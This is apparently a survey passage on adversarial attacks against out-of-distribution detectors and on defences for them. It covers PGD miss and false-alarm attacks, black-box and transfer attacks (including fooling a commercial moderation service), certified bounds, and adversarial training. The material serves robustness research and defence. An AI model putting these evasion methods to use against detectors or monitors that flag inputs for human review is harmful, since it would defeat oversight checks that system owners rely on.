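# Adversarial robustness of out-of-distribution detectors, and whether guarantees are achievable for graph models

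## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what it means for one to be robust

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and decides, for each input, whether to rely on the model's answer. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the population the model was built for, and OOD otherwise. When the detector flags an input, the system can decline to answer, run further checks or pass the case to a person.

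What counts as "the population" depends on the application. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Most research concerns semantic shift. A food classifier should reject a selfie, but it should normally still classify a plate of rice in odd lighting. In medical imaging, a model's owners may prefer to reject inputs with either kind of shift.

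### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for an input $x$, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)}+\dots+e^{f_K(x)}}$$

A classifier's class probabilities always sum to one, so it cannot answer "none of the above". Even for a strange input, the probabilities are often far from evenly spread. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network's confidence was 0.99 on a picture of a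 house number from the SVHN dataset, almost the same as the 1.0 it gave a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a partial mathematical explanation for networks built from the common ReLU activation, $\max(0,t)$. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) on each. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters a region and never leaves it. From there the logits grow at different constant rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the top probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction under a mild condition on the weights. However, the theorem needs an unbounded input space and pixel values are bounded, so it does not directly prove the overconfidence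 observed on images.

Graph data raise the same problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe an online shop whose model classifies each transaction by its links to accounts, devices and payment tokens. When fraudsters change their methods, some transactions have patterns absent from the training data, but the model still assigns them to its existing classes. A detector could flag them for additional checks. In drug screening, the unfamiliar input may be a whole molecule built on a scaffold absent from the training data. Chemists should validate its predicted properties before acting on them.

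### Scores and thresholds

Nearly all detectors compute a number, the OOD score $S(x)$, which is meant to be larger for less familiar inputs. The detector flags $x$ when $S(x)>\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Many papers publish scores that measure familiarity instead, so the formulas below reverse their sign.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

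$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=-\max_k p_k(x)$$

Liu and colleagues replaced it with the energy, minus the log-sum-exp of the logits:

$$S_{\mathrm{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

The two are related by $\log\max_k p_k(x)=S_{\mathrm{energy}}(x)+\max_k f_k(x)$. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. If a three-class network outputs the logits $(10,0,0)$ for one input and $(5,-5,-5)$ for another, the softmax probabilities are identical, but the energies are about $-10$ and $-5$, so the energy score ranks the second input as stranger. It likewise ranked the house number, with an energy of $-7.11$, as stranger than the CIFAR-10 photograph, with $-11.19$. Energy needs no retraining and is still used; *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for images of plant disease, applies it with the same sign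 as here.

The third score ignores the logits and looks at the network's internal features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of the layer just before the logits, $\mu_c$ the average of $\phi$ over the training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

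$$S_{\mathrm{Mah}}(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little.

Developers choose the threshold $\tau$ using ID data, because they rarely have a representative sample of the OOD inputs they will meet. They set some ID data aside, compute its scores and put $\tau$ at, say, the 95th percentile. About 5% of future ID inputs will then trigger a false alarm, provided they resemble the held-out ones. This procedure does not determine the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, so developers have to measure that on test outliers.

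### AUROC and FPR95

The literature mostly uses two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with half credit for a tie. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 50% for chance and 100% for a perfect ranking. FPR95, where FPR stands for "false positive rate", is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. Accepted OOD inputs are called false positives because ID is usually treated as the positive class.

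Suppose five ID inputs have scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five OOD inputs have scores 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The OOD inputs scoring 5 and 6 each rank above four of the five ID inputs, and the other three rank above all five, so the AUROC over the 25 ID–OOD pairs is $(4+4+5+5+5)/25=92\%$. With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, which puts $\tau$ at 7. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs scoring 5 and 6, so its FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%, despite the high AUROC.

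Cai and colleagues point out that some studies define FPR95 differently, as the share of ID inputs rejected when 95% of OOD inputs are caught. Under this definition, the threshold in the example would have to drop to just below 5, and one ID input in five would trigger an alarm, so the same ten scores would give 20% instead of 40%. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition each study uses.

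The two measures can also rank detectors differently. In tests without an adversary, Liu and colleagues found that switching from softmax confidence to energy on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

### Robustness in both directions

An attacker can fool a detector in two ways. A miss attack makes a small change to an OOD input that lowers its score to the threshold or below, so the detector accepts it. A false-alarm attack makes a small change to an ID input that raises its score above the threshold, so the detector rejects it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with a car. In the miss attack, the attacker alters a picture of a mailbox, which is outside the known classes, and the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In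 the false-alarm attack, the attacker alters a picture of a real stop sign, the detector rejects it, and the car fails to act correctly.

"Small" needs a definition, and this is the perturbation budget. For images the usual choice bounds the change to every pixel. With $\delta$ standing for the change, the permitted set is

$$B(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\ \text{is a valid image}\}$$

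where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon=1/255$ allows one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. A detector is robust at an OOD input $x$ if

$$\min_{\delta\in B(x)}S(x+\delta)>\tau$$

and robust at an ID input $x$ if

$$\max_{\delta\in B(x)}S(x+\delta)\le\tau.$$

Since $\delta=0$ is always allowed, both conditions require the detector to be right about the unaltered input too. And both are needed: a detector that flags everything is immune to miss attacks, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. Chen and colleagues combine the two by averaging the worst-case error rates over ID and OOD inputs:

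$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{ID}}\max_{\delta\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}\{S(x+\delta)>\tau\}+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{OOD}}\max_{\delta\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}\{S(x+\delta)\le\tau\}\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The ten-input example shows how quickly performance can drop. Suppose the budget lets an attacker move any score by 3 points, and $\tau$ stays at 7.

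| Situation | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | OOD accepted | ID flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 92% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Miss attacks only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 66% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Attacks in both directions | 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 30% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An AUROC of 30% is worse than guessing: the attacks have largely reversed the ranking.

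This assumes that a change within the budget does not affect whether the input truly belongs to the distribution, so that a slightly altered mailbox is still a mailbox. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) argues that the neighbourhood of one test outlier covers very little of the space of possible outliers, so resistance within it does not establish resistance to other kinds of outliers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets match real threats poorly but defend their use because a model that fails under this restricted attacker will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

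Robust detection differs from robust classification, which requires that no permitted change to an ID input alter the predicted class. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector. A network can keep the label "stop sign" for an image after every permitted change, even if one of those changes lowers its confidence enough for the detector to flag the image as out-of-distribution.

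The other goal is to detect adversarial examples, meaning ID inputs that someone has altered to fool the classifier. Lee and colleagues use the Mahalanobis score for both this and OOD detection, but treat them as separate tasks, and Karunanayake and colleagues note that using one method for both has required different parameters for each. Chen and colleagues count it as an error to flag an ID input with an invisible perturbation, because a stop sign altered this way is still a stop sign. When they perturbed CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 to fool the classifier, the nine detectors they tried flagged between 4% and 13% of them, with thresholds that kept 95% of clean ID inputs. That is close to what a detector should do by their definition, though it is a poor result for someone who wants to detect tampering.

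### Failed attacks and proofs

Checking robustness means finding the worst change within the budget, and an exact search is usually infeasible for a neural network. Random trials are not a substitute because they can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore run attacks, typically by following the gradient of the score, and report how often these succeed.

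Empirical claims of robustness depend on the strength of the attacks used to test them. A successful attack proves that a model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) stresses, a stronger attack might succeed. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a defence for image classifiers. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, succeeded on 52% of inputs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, while an adaptive attack, designed around the details of that defence, succeeded on more than 85%.

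A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the detector's decision on a given input, or move its score past a stated limit. It therefore covers all attacks within the budget, including ones not yet invented. The proof relies on a conservative bound on the worst case, and if that bound is loose, the proof may fail even though the detector is robust.

Worst-case AUROC is the AUROC that remains when every OOD input has been moved to the point within the budget that best fools the detector. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains that attacks give an upper bound on this value and proofs give a lower bound. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports both bounds for detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD and $\epsilon=0.01$.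 ACET, which trains on attacked outliers, kept an AUROC of 74.5% under the paper's attacks, but its guaranteed AUROC was 0%. GOOD<sub>80</sub>, a version of the paper's own method, scored only 48.2% under attack, with 42.3% guaranteed.

ACET's true worst case lies somewhere between 0% and 74.5%, so the 0% does not prove that it fails. Its worst case may well be better than that of GOOD<sub>80</sub>, which lies between 42.3% and 48.2%. GOOD<sub>80</sub> guarantees at least 42.3%, which is slightly below chance. Guarantees for individual images can be more informative. For one chimpanzee picture, the proof shows that the network's confidence in any of the ten classes never exceeds 22.7% for any perturbation within the budget.

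### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes, edges between them and, usually, a list of features for each node. In node-level detection, the input is one node, such as a transaction, within a larger graph, and its score $S(v;G)$ depends on the node $v$ and the surrounding graph $G$. ID and OOD nodes can be neighbours. In graph-level detection, the input is an entire graph, such as a molecule, and the score is $S(G)$.

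Most graph models are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute each node's representation by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours. This is called message passing. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) writes round $k$ as

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{UP}^{(k)}\Big(\mathrm{AGG}^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)}:\ u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's own features and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGG gathers the representations, for instance by averaging, and UP transforms the result, typically with a learned matrix and a nonlinear function. After $L$ rounds, a node's representation depends on everything within $L$ steps of it. For graph-level tasks the model then pools all the node representations into one.

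The scores defined earlier apply directly to graph nodes. In *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compute the energy from a node's logits exactly as for an image. Their detector, GNNSafe, then averages these energies over neighbouring nodes. They call the energy score "provably effective", but the proof shows that training tends to lower the energy of ID data. It does not include an attacker or a perturbation budget, so it does not certify robustness.

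Message passing lets an attacker change a node's score without changing the node's own features. Suppose a node has the single feature 8 and two neighbours with feature 2, and the score is the average after one round: $(8+2+2)/3=4$. With $\tau=3.5$, the detector flags the node. If the attacker adds one edge to a node with feature 0, the average becomes $(8+2+2+0)/4=3$ and the detector accepts the node. Budgets for graphs therefore limit the number of changed edges or changed features, and they need to specify which nodes the attacker controls.

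## How a detector is attacked, and what happens to one without a defence

The usual attack on an image detector is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker is white-box, meaning they know the network's weights and the score's formula, so they can compute how changing each pixel affects the score. Pixel values, unlike the edges of a graph, can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can improve an altered image gradually.

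### Projected gradient descent on the score

The attacker searches for the worst permitted change, which means the lowest score for an OOD input or the highest for an ID input:

$$\text{miss: }\min_{\delta\in B(x)}S(x+\delta)\qquad\qquad\text{false alarm: }\max_{\delta\in B(x)}S(x+\delta)$$

The attacker starts from a random change $\delta$ inside the budget and repeats the update

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{B(x)}\Big(\delta+d\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

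with $d=-1$ for a miss attack and $d=+1$ for a false alarm. The gradient $\nabla_x S$ gives the rate at which the score rises with each pixel value. Taking its sign keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves by the same step size $\alpha$. This suits a budget that limits each pixel separately, because moving one pixel less does not allow another to move more.

The projection $\Pi_{B(x)}$ brings the result back into the budget by clipping each pixel value, first to within $\epsilon$ of the original and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon=8/255$, or about 0.03, a pixel that started at 0.98 could rise to 1.01 after the first clip, and the second lowers it to 1.

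Most evaluations stop after a fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues took ten steps of 1/255. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), which proposes a training defence, used 40 steps of 0.5/255 within a budget of 8/255. With ID and OOD inputs both under attack, its detector's average AUROC was 63.06% after 5 steps, 61.81% after 40 and 61.75% after 120, so steps beyond 40 made the attack almost no stronger. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) used at least 100 steps and, where the attack had not converged by then, continued until its loss stopped improving. An attacker who only wants an input accepted can stop as soon as the score reaches the threshold, but measuring worst-case AUROC requires continuing, because AUROC depends on how far each score moves.

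Researchers often follow the gradient of a substitute for $S$. For detectors based on softmax probabilities, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output:

$$C(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)$$

It is smallest when all $K$ classes are equally probable. A miss attack raises $C$ and a false-alarm attack lowers it.

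A substitute is useful only if it changes with the detector's score. The logits $(10,0,0)$ and $(5,-5,-5)$ give the same value of $C$, although their energies differ by 5, so an attack on $C$ overlooks changes in energy caused by shifting every logit equally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues warn that their substitute may likewise overestimate the robustness of detectors based on Mahalanobis distance. For a detector with an extra "unknown" class, they attack the probability of that class instead.

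### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model separates two classes by computing $z=w^{\top}x+b$ and assigns the first class the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05. For one OOD image, $z=0$. The model's confidence is therefore 0.50, the lowest possible with two classes, so a softmax detector flags the image.

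To raise the confidence, the attacker moves each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Leaving aside pixels already close to 0 or 1, $z$ changes by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{3072}|w_i|=\epsilon\times3072\times0.05=153.6\,\epsilon$$

At $\epsilon=1/255$ this is 0.60, which raises the confidence to about 0.65. At $\epsilon=8/255$ it is 4.82, which raises the confidence to 0.99. On average, each of the 3,072 pixel values contributes less than 0.002 to that total, but all the contributions have the same sign.

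Random noise of the same size changes the confidence far less. If every weight has magnitude 0.05 and each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical change in $z$ is $\sqrt{3072}\times0.05\times8/255\approx0.09$, which moves the confidence only to about 0.52. A detector can therefore look stable under random noise and still fail under attack.

An attacker can also use the same budget, $\epsilon=8/255$, to lower an ID image's confidence from 0.99 to 0.50, which could trigger a false alarm. In a linear model, a single step finds the worst case because the gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

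### Why attacking the class label is the wrong test

Some evaluations run a standard attack on the classifier and then check whether the detector flags the altered images. Such an attack raises the classifier's loss on the correct class, but an OOD input has no correct class. On an ID input, the attack does not target the detector's score, so the final score depends on where the attack stops. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to the image that alters its label, stops near the boundary between two classes, where softmax confidence is at most about one half and a detector may well flag the image. PGD can push the same image further, until the network is confident in the wrong class and the detector accepts it.

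Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, draw this distinction and then study attacks on the classifier. They examined 16 post-hoc detectors, which run on an already trained classifier, and rated two as partly robust and none as fully robust. They want a detector to flag altered ID images, but Chen and colleagues would count such a flag as a false alarm.

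*TriScore* (2026), which introduces a post-hoc detector of the same name, shows how misleading it can be to test a detector with an attack that targets only the label. The table gives the share of inputs that are both misclassified and undetected after an attack, with a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs. The first attack targets only the label, and the second also targets the detector's score. The result for the second is at the best weighting of its two goals.

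| Network | Label attack only | Attack on label and score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T is the safest of the four networks under the label attack but the least safe under the combined attack. The combined attack's success rate fell to between 15% and 24% when the attacker put most of the weight on the score, presumably because many images kept their correct label. The combined attack must give an altered ID image a wrong label without being noticed, which is harder than a miss attack on an outlier, where any accepted label will do.

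A classifier that resists label attacks does not necessarily make a robust detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane, with two square regions for the known classes and two for outliers. A network trained only against attacks on the known classes labelled those points correctly under every permitted change, but altered outliers could still pass as in-distribution. The regions were far enough apart for a perfect solution to exist, and training against attacks on both known points and outliers produced one.

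### Attacks that start from outliers

Sehwag and colleagues ran an early test of detectors on altered outliers. For each OOD image, they picked a random CIFAR-10 class and used PGD to make the network assign the image to that class with high confidence. This is formally an attack on the label, but when a detector relies on confidence, it is largely the same as attacking the detector.

They tested two detectors, each with a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs. The first, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before the softmax and nudges each input towards higher confidence before scoring it. The second, a confidence-calibrated classifier, is trained to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes on synthetic outliers. The table gives the share of attacked outliers that each detector accepted.

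| Source of the outliers | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Calibrated, ε = 8/255 | Calibrated, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of the outliers from every source. Its apparent strength on noise depended on the network. With a different architecture, it missed almost all the attacked noise images.

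The calibrated detector's large apparent advantage is in doubt because the attack missed changes that would have fooled it. Even with no limit on the change, the miss rate stayed well below 100%, although an attacker could then replace the outlier with a real CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector would normally accept. The figures near 47% are therefore a lower limit on how often the detector can be fooled. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

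They also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist label attacks. At $\epsilon=8/255$, the attack produced the target class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of VOC12 photographs and 87.9% of noise images. The training protected the region around the ID data much better than the rest of the input space.

### Detectors in 2020: a single pixel step

Chen and colleagues attacked the detectors' scores directly, to make OOD inputs pass as in-distribution (a miss) or in-distribution inputs register as OOD (a false alarm). They trained DenseNets on German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used six OOD test sets for each. For softmax-based detectors, the miss attack lowered the entropy of the output, and the false-alarm attack pushed the output towards the uniform distribution. The Mahalanobis detector combined distances from several layers through a logistic regression, so they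 followed the gradient of that regression's loss.

The table shows the average AUROC before and after an attack on both ID and OOD inputs, with a budget of 1/255, a single pixel step. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across classes on a large set of outliers.

| Detector | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98.5% → 73.3% | 91.6% → 10.3% | 71.9% → 2.4% |
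| ODIN | 98.8% → 75.4% | 93.9% → 28.5% | 83.6% → 21.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.3% → 70.5% | 88.5% → 32.5% | 70.9% → 17.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.9% → 96.1% | 98.5% → 25.1% | 87.7% → 2.9% |

Good performance on unaltered images gave little protection. Outlier exposure was the best of the four detectors on CIFAR-10, but it still fell well below chance under attack. The traffic-sign detectors did better at this budget, but at a budget of 4/255 the AUROC of softmax confidence was 6.4% on traffic signs and 0.12% on CIFAR-10.

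The Mahalanobis detector's lead on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to a weaker attack. The detector slightly alters each input before scoring it, and the attack did not account for this step. Even so, the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.9% at a perturbation size of 2/255. Chen and colleagues then proposed a defence, ALOE, which trains on attacked in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples.

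### Why AUROC can fall far below 50%

PGD raises the scores of ID inputs and lowers those of OOD inputs, and it continues after the two groups overlap. The groups can therefore end up in reverse order, with an AUROC below 50%. An attack that only made them indistinguishable would leave the AUROC at 50%.

Take one ID input and one OOD input, and let $g$ be the amount by which the OOD score exceeds the ID score before the attack. If the attacker can raise the ID score by $a$ and lower the OOD score by $b$, the pair changes order when

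$$a+b>g.$$

If only the OOD input is attacked, the condition is $b>g$. In the linear example, the ID image at confidence 0.99 and the OOD image at 0.50 are 4.82 apart in $z$. Attacking one image closes this gap at $\epsilon=8/255$, while attacking both closes it at 4/255. If every ID-OOD pair changes order, the AUROC is zero. Chen and colleagues observed nearly this result with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where attacks moved the confidences of ID images towards 0 and those of OOD images towards 1.

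At larger perturbation budgets, attacking only the ID images or only the OOD images is enough to defeat a detector. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a network trained with outlier exposure, using CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD and $\epsilon=8/255$. Its AUROC fell from 90.63% to 0.37% when they attacked only the ID images, to 0.18% with only the OOD images attacked, and to 0.01% with both.

Reversing the rule to accept high scores would not fix a detector with such a low AUROC. The reversed detector would be wrong on unaltered inputs, and an attacker who knew about the reversal would push the scores the other way.

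FPR95 is also harder to interpret when an evaluation attacks both ID and OOD inputs, because its threshold has to accept 95% of the ID inputs in the test, including those whose scores an attacker has raised. This helps explain why softmax confidence on traffic signs had an FPR95 of 97.6% under attack, although its AUROC was still 73.3%. A deployed detector's threshold is already fixed, so its owner learns more from the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at that threshold. An attacker who controls both kinds of input is also a less common threat, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues call that scenario more speculative for a self-driving car. They report results for each direction of attack separately and for both together.

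### Large pretrained models

By 2022 the best detectors used large networks pretrained on millions of images. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested whether the better features of such networks also made detectors more robust, using ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The detector had to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which is difficult because the images look alike and differ only in their classes. With the Mahalanobis score, the network reached an AUROC of 97.98% on unaltered images, above the human benchmark of about 96%.

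Fort attacked 128 OOD images and left the ID images unchanged. The attack took 30 signed gradient steps, and Fort recorded the scores when the largest pixel change was 1/255.

| Detector | OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, softmax confidence | CIFAR-10 | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| ViT, relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.11% | 71.84% |
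| CLIP with class names | CIFAR-10 | 94.68% | below 10% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | SVHN | 99.40% | 34.47% |
| ViT, relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 97.19% | 43.22% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. It held up best against CIFAR-10 but lost much of its advantage against SVHN. The SVHN results also show that an outlier that looks very different from the training data is not necessarily harder to disguise. Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the pair kept 68.67% under attack, compared with about 55% for each network alone.

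These figures depend heavily on where the attacker intervenes. CIFAR images have 32 by 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384 by 384 for the transformer. The attack in the table changed the enlarged image, which has 442,368 values, 144 times as many as the original. When Fort restricted the attacker to the original pixels, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 93.11%. As in the linear model, an attacker who can change more values can add up more small effects. The 41.33% therefore applies when the attacker can alter the image after enlargement, or when the system receives large images to begin with. A stronger attack on the original pixels might lower the AUROC further, since Fort used a simple one on a small sample.

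Later tests have confirmed that undefended detectors fail, and have shown more clearly how much the result depends on the attack budget and on which inputs are attacked. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tested four standard scores on CIFAR-10, attacking only the OOD inputs. The scores' AUROC was 53% to 58% at a budget of 2/255, but less than 6% at 8/255.

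### Detectors built on vision-language models

CLIP, the last kind of model that Fort tested, learns from images with captions and computes a similarity between any image and any piece of text. Its user can therefore build a detector from words alone. Fort's version compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with names of likely OOD classes. With the sign used here, its score is

$$S_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x)=\max_{u\in\text{OOD names}}\mathrm{sim}(x,u)-\max_{t\in\text{ID names}}\mathrm{sim}(x,t)$$

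The text stays fixed, but the similarities vary smoothly with the pixels, so PGD works as before.

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how research has since moved towards detectors built on CLIP-like models. *NegRefine* (2025) summarises two influential ones, MCM and NegLabel. MCM applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the ID class names and uses the largest probability as its measure of familiarity. NegLabel adds a large set of "negative" labels from WordNet, a dictionary database, and checks whether the image matches the ID names better than the negative labels.

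No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to target these scores, so Fort's small experiment remains the most direct evidence. Recent attacks on CLIP's class labels support the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), PGD reduced the average accuracy of three undefended CLIP models from between 47% and 62% to 0.2% or less. Its test sets are labelled "ImageNet-OOD", but the experiment measured classification, not outlier detection. MCM and NegLabel use the same kind of image-text similarity that these attacks manipulate, so they are probably vulnerable too, but their miss rates under attack can't be given until someone has attacked their scores.

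### Attackers who cannot see the model

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by querying the system and observing its outputs. Sehwag and colleagues did this with Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which returned confidences for "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. They started from 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the service rated safe. With an average of 3,000 queries, they made the service classify every image as each of the four objectionable kinds, with a mean confidence of 0.7. The target was a classifier without an OOD detector, but the method needs only numerical outputs, so it would also work on a detector that reveals its score.

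Square Attack needs no gradient. It tries random changes and keeps those that help. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted it to detection and ran it for 1,000 iterations against their defended detector, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. They attacked both the ID and OOD images. The AUROC fell from 85.71% to 68.56%, whereas white-box PGD lowered it to 45.48%.

The attacker can also avoid querying the detector by preparing images on a substitute model and hoping that they fool the detector too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked their own detector with images prepared on ATD, another defended detector. Their detector's AUROC was 69.15%, close to its result under Square Attack.

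Attacks can transfer much more easily from one score to another. The images that defeated the detector in *TriScore* also evaded softmax confidence, energy and three other standard scores at least 99% of the time, although the attacker had not optimised against any of them. Switching among these scores, or keeping the choice secret, would therefore have offered almost no protection.

How well attacks transfer between networks varies more. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies a related problem, telling real images from generated ones, and tests all 3,540 ordered pairs of substitute and target among 60 detectors. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a network architecture or training data. A target that resisted attacks from one substitute, or from many on average, could still be vulnerable to another. Many OOD detectors run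 on public pretrained networks, which an attacker can use as the substitute, so a black-box test of such a detector should include substitutes built on the same network.

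## Training a detector to withstand attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to give the right output on the altered inputs. A detector needs this training for both ID inputs and outliers, because training against attacks on one gives little protection against attacks on the other. Developers don't know which OOD inputs the detector will receive, so they train on a substitute collection, called auxiliary outliers. The main difficulties are choosing these outliers and limiting the loss of performance on unaltered inputs.

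### The min-max objective

ALOE, the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed, adds attacks to outlier exposure. It looks for the network weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathrm{ID}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x)}-\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{aux}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B(x)}C(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$, "aux" stands for the auxiliary outliers, and $C$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, which the PGD attacks above also used.

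The first term penalises low confidence in the correct class under the worst permitted change to each ID image, which helps prevent both wrong labels and false alarms. If $p_y$ stays above 0.9 for every permitted change, the label stays correct. The largest class probability also stays above 0.9, so a softmax detector that accepts images above that threshold raises no false alarm.

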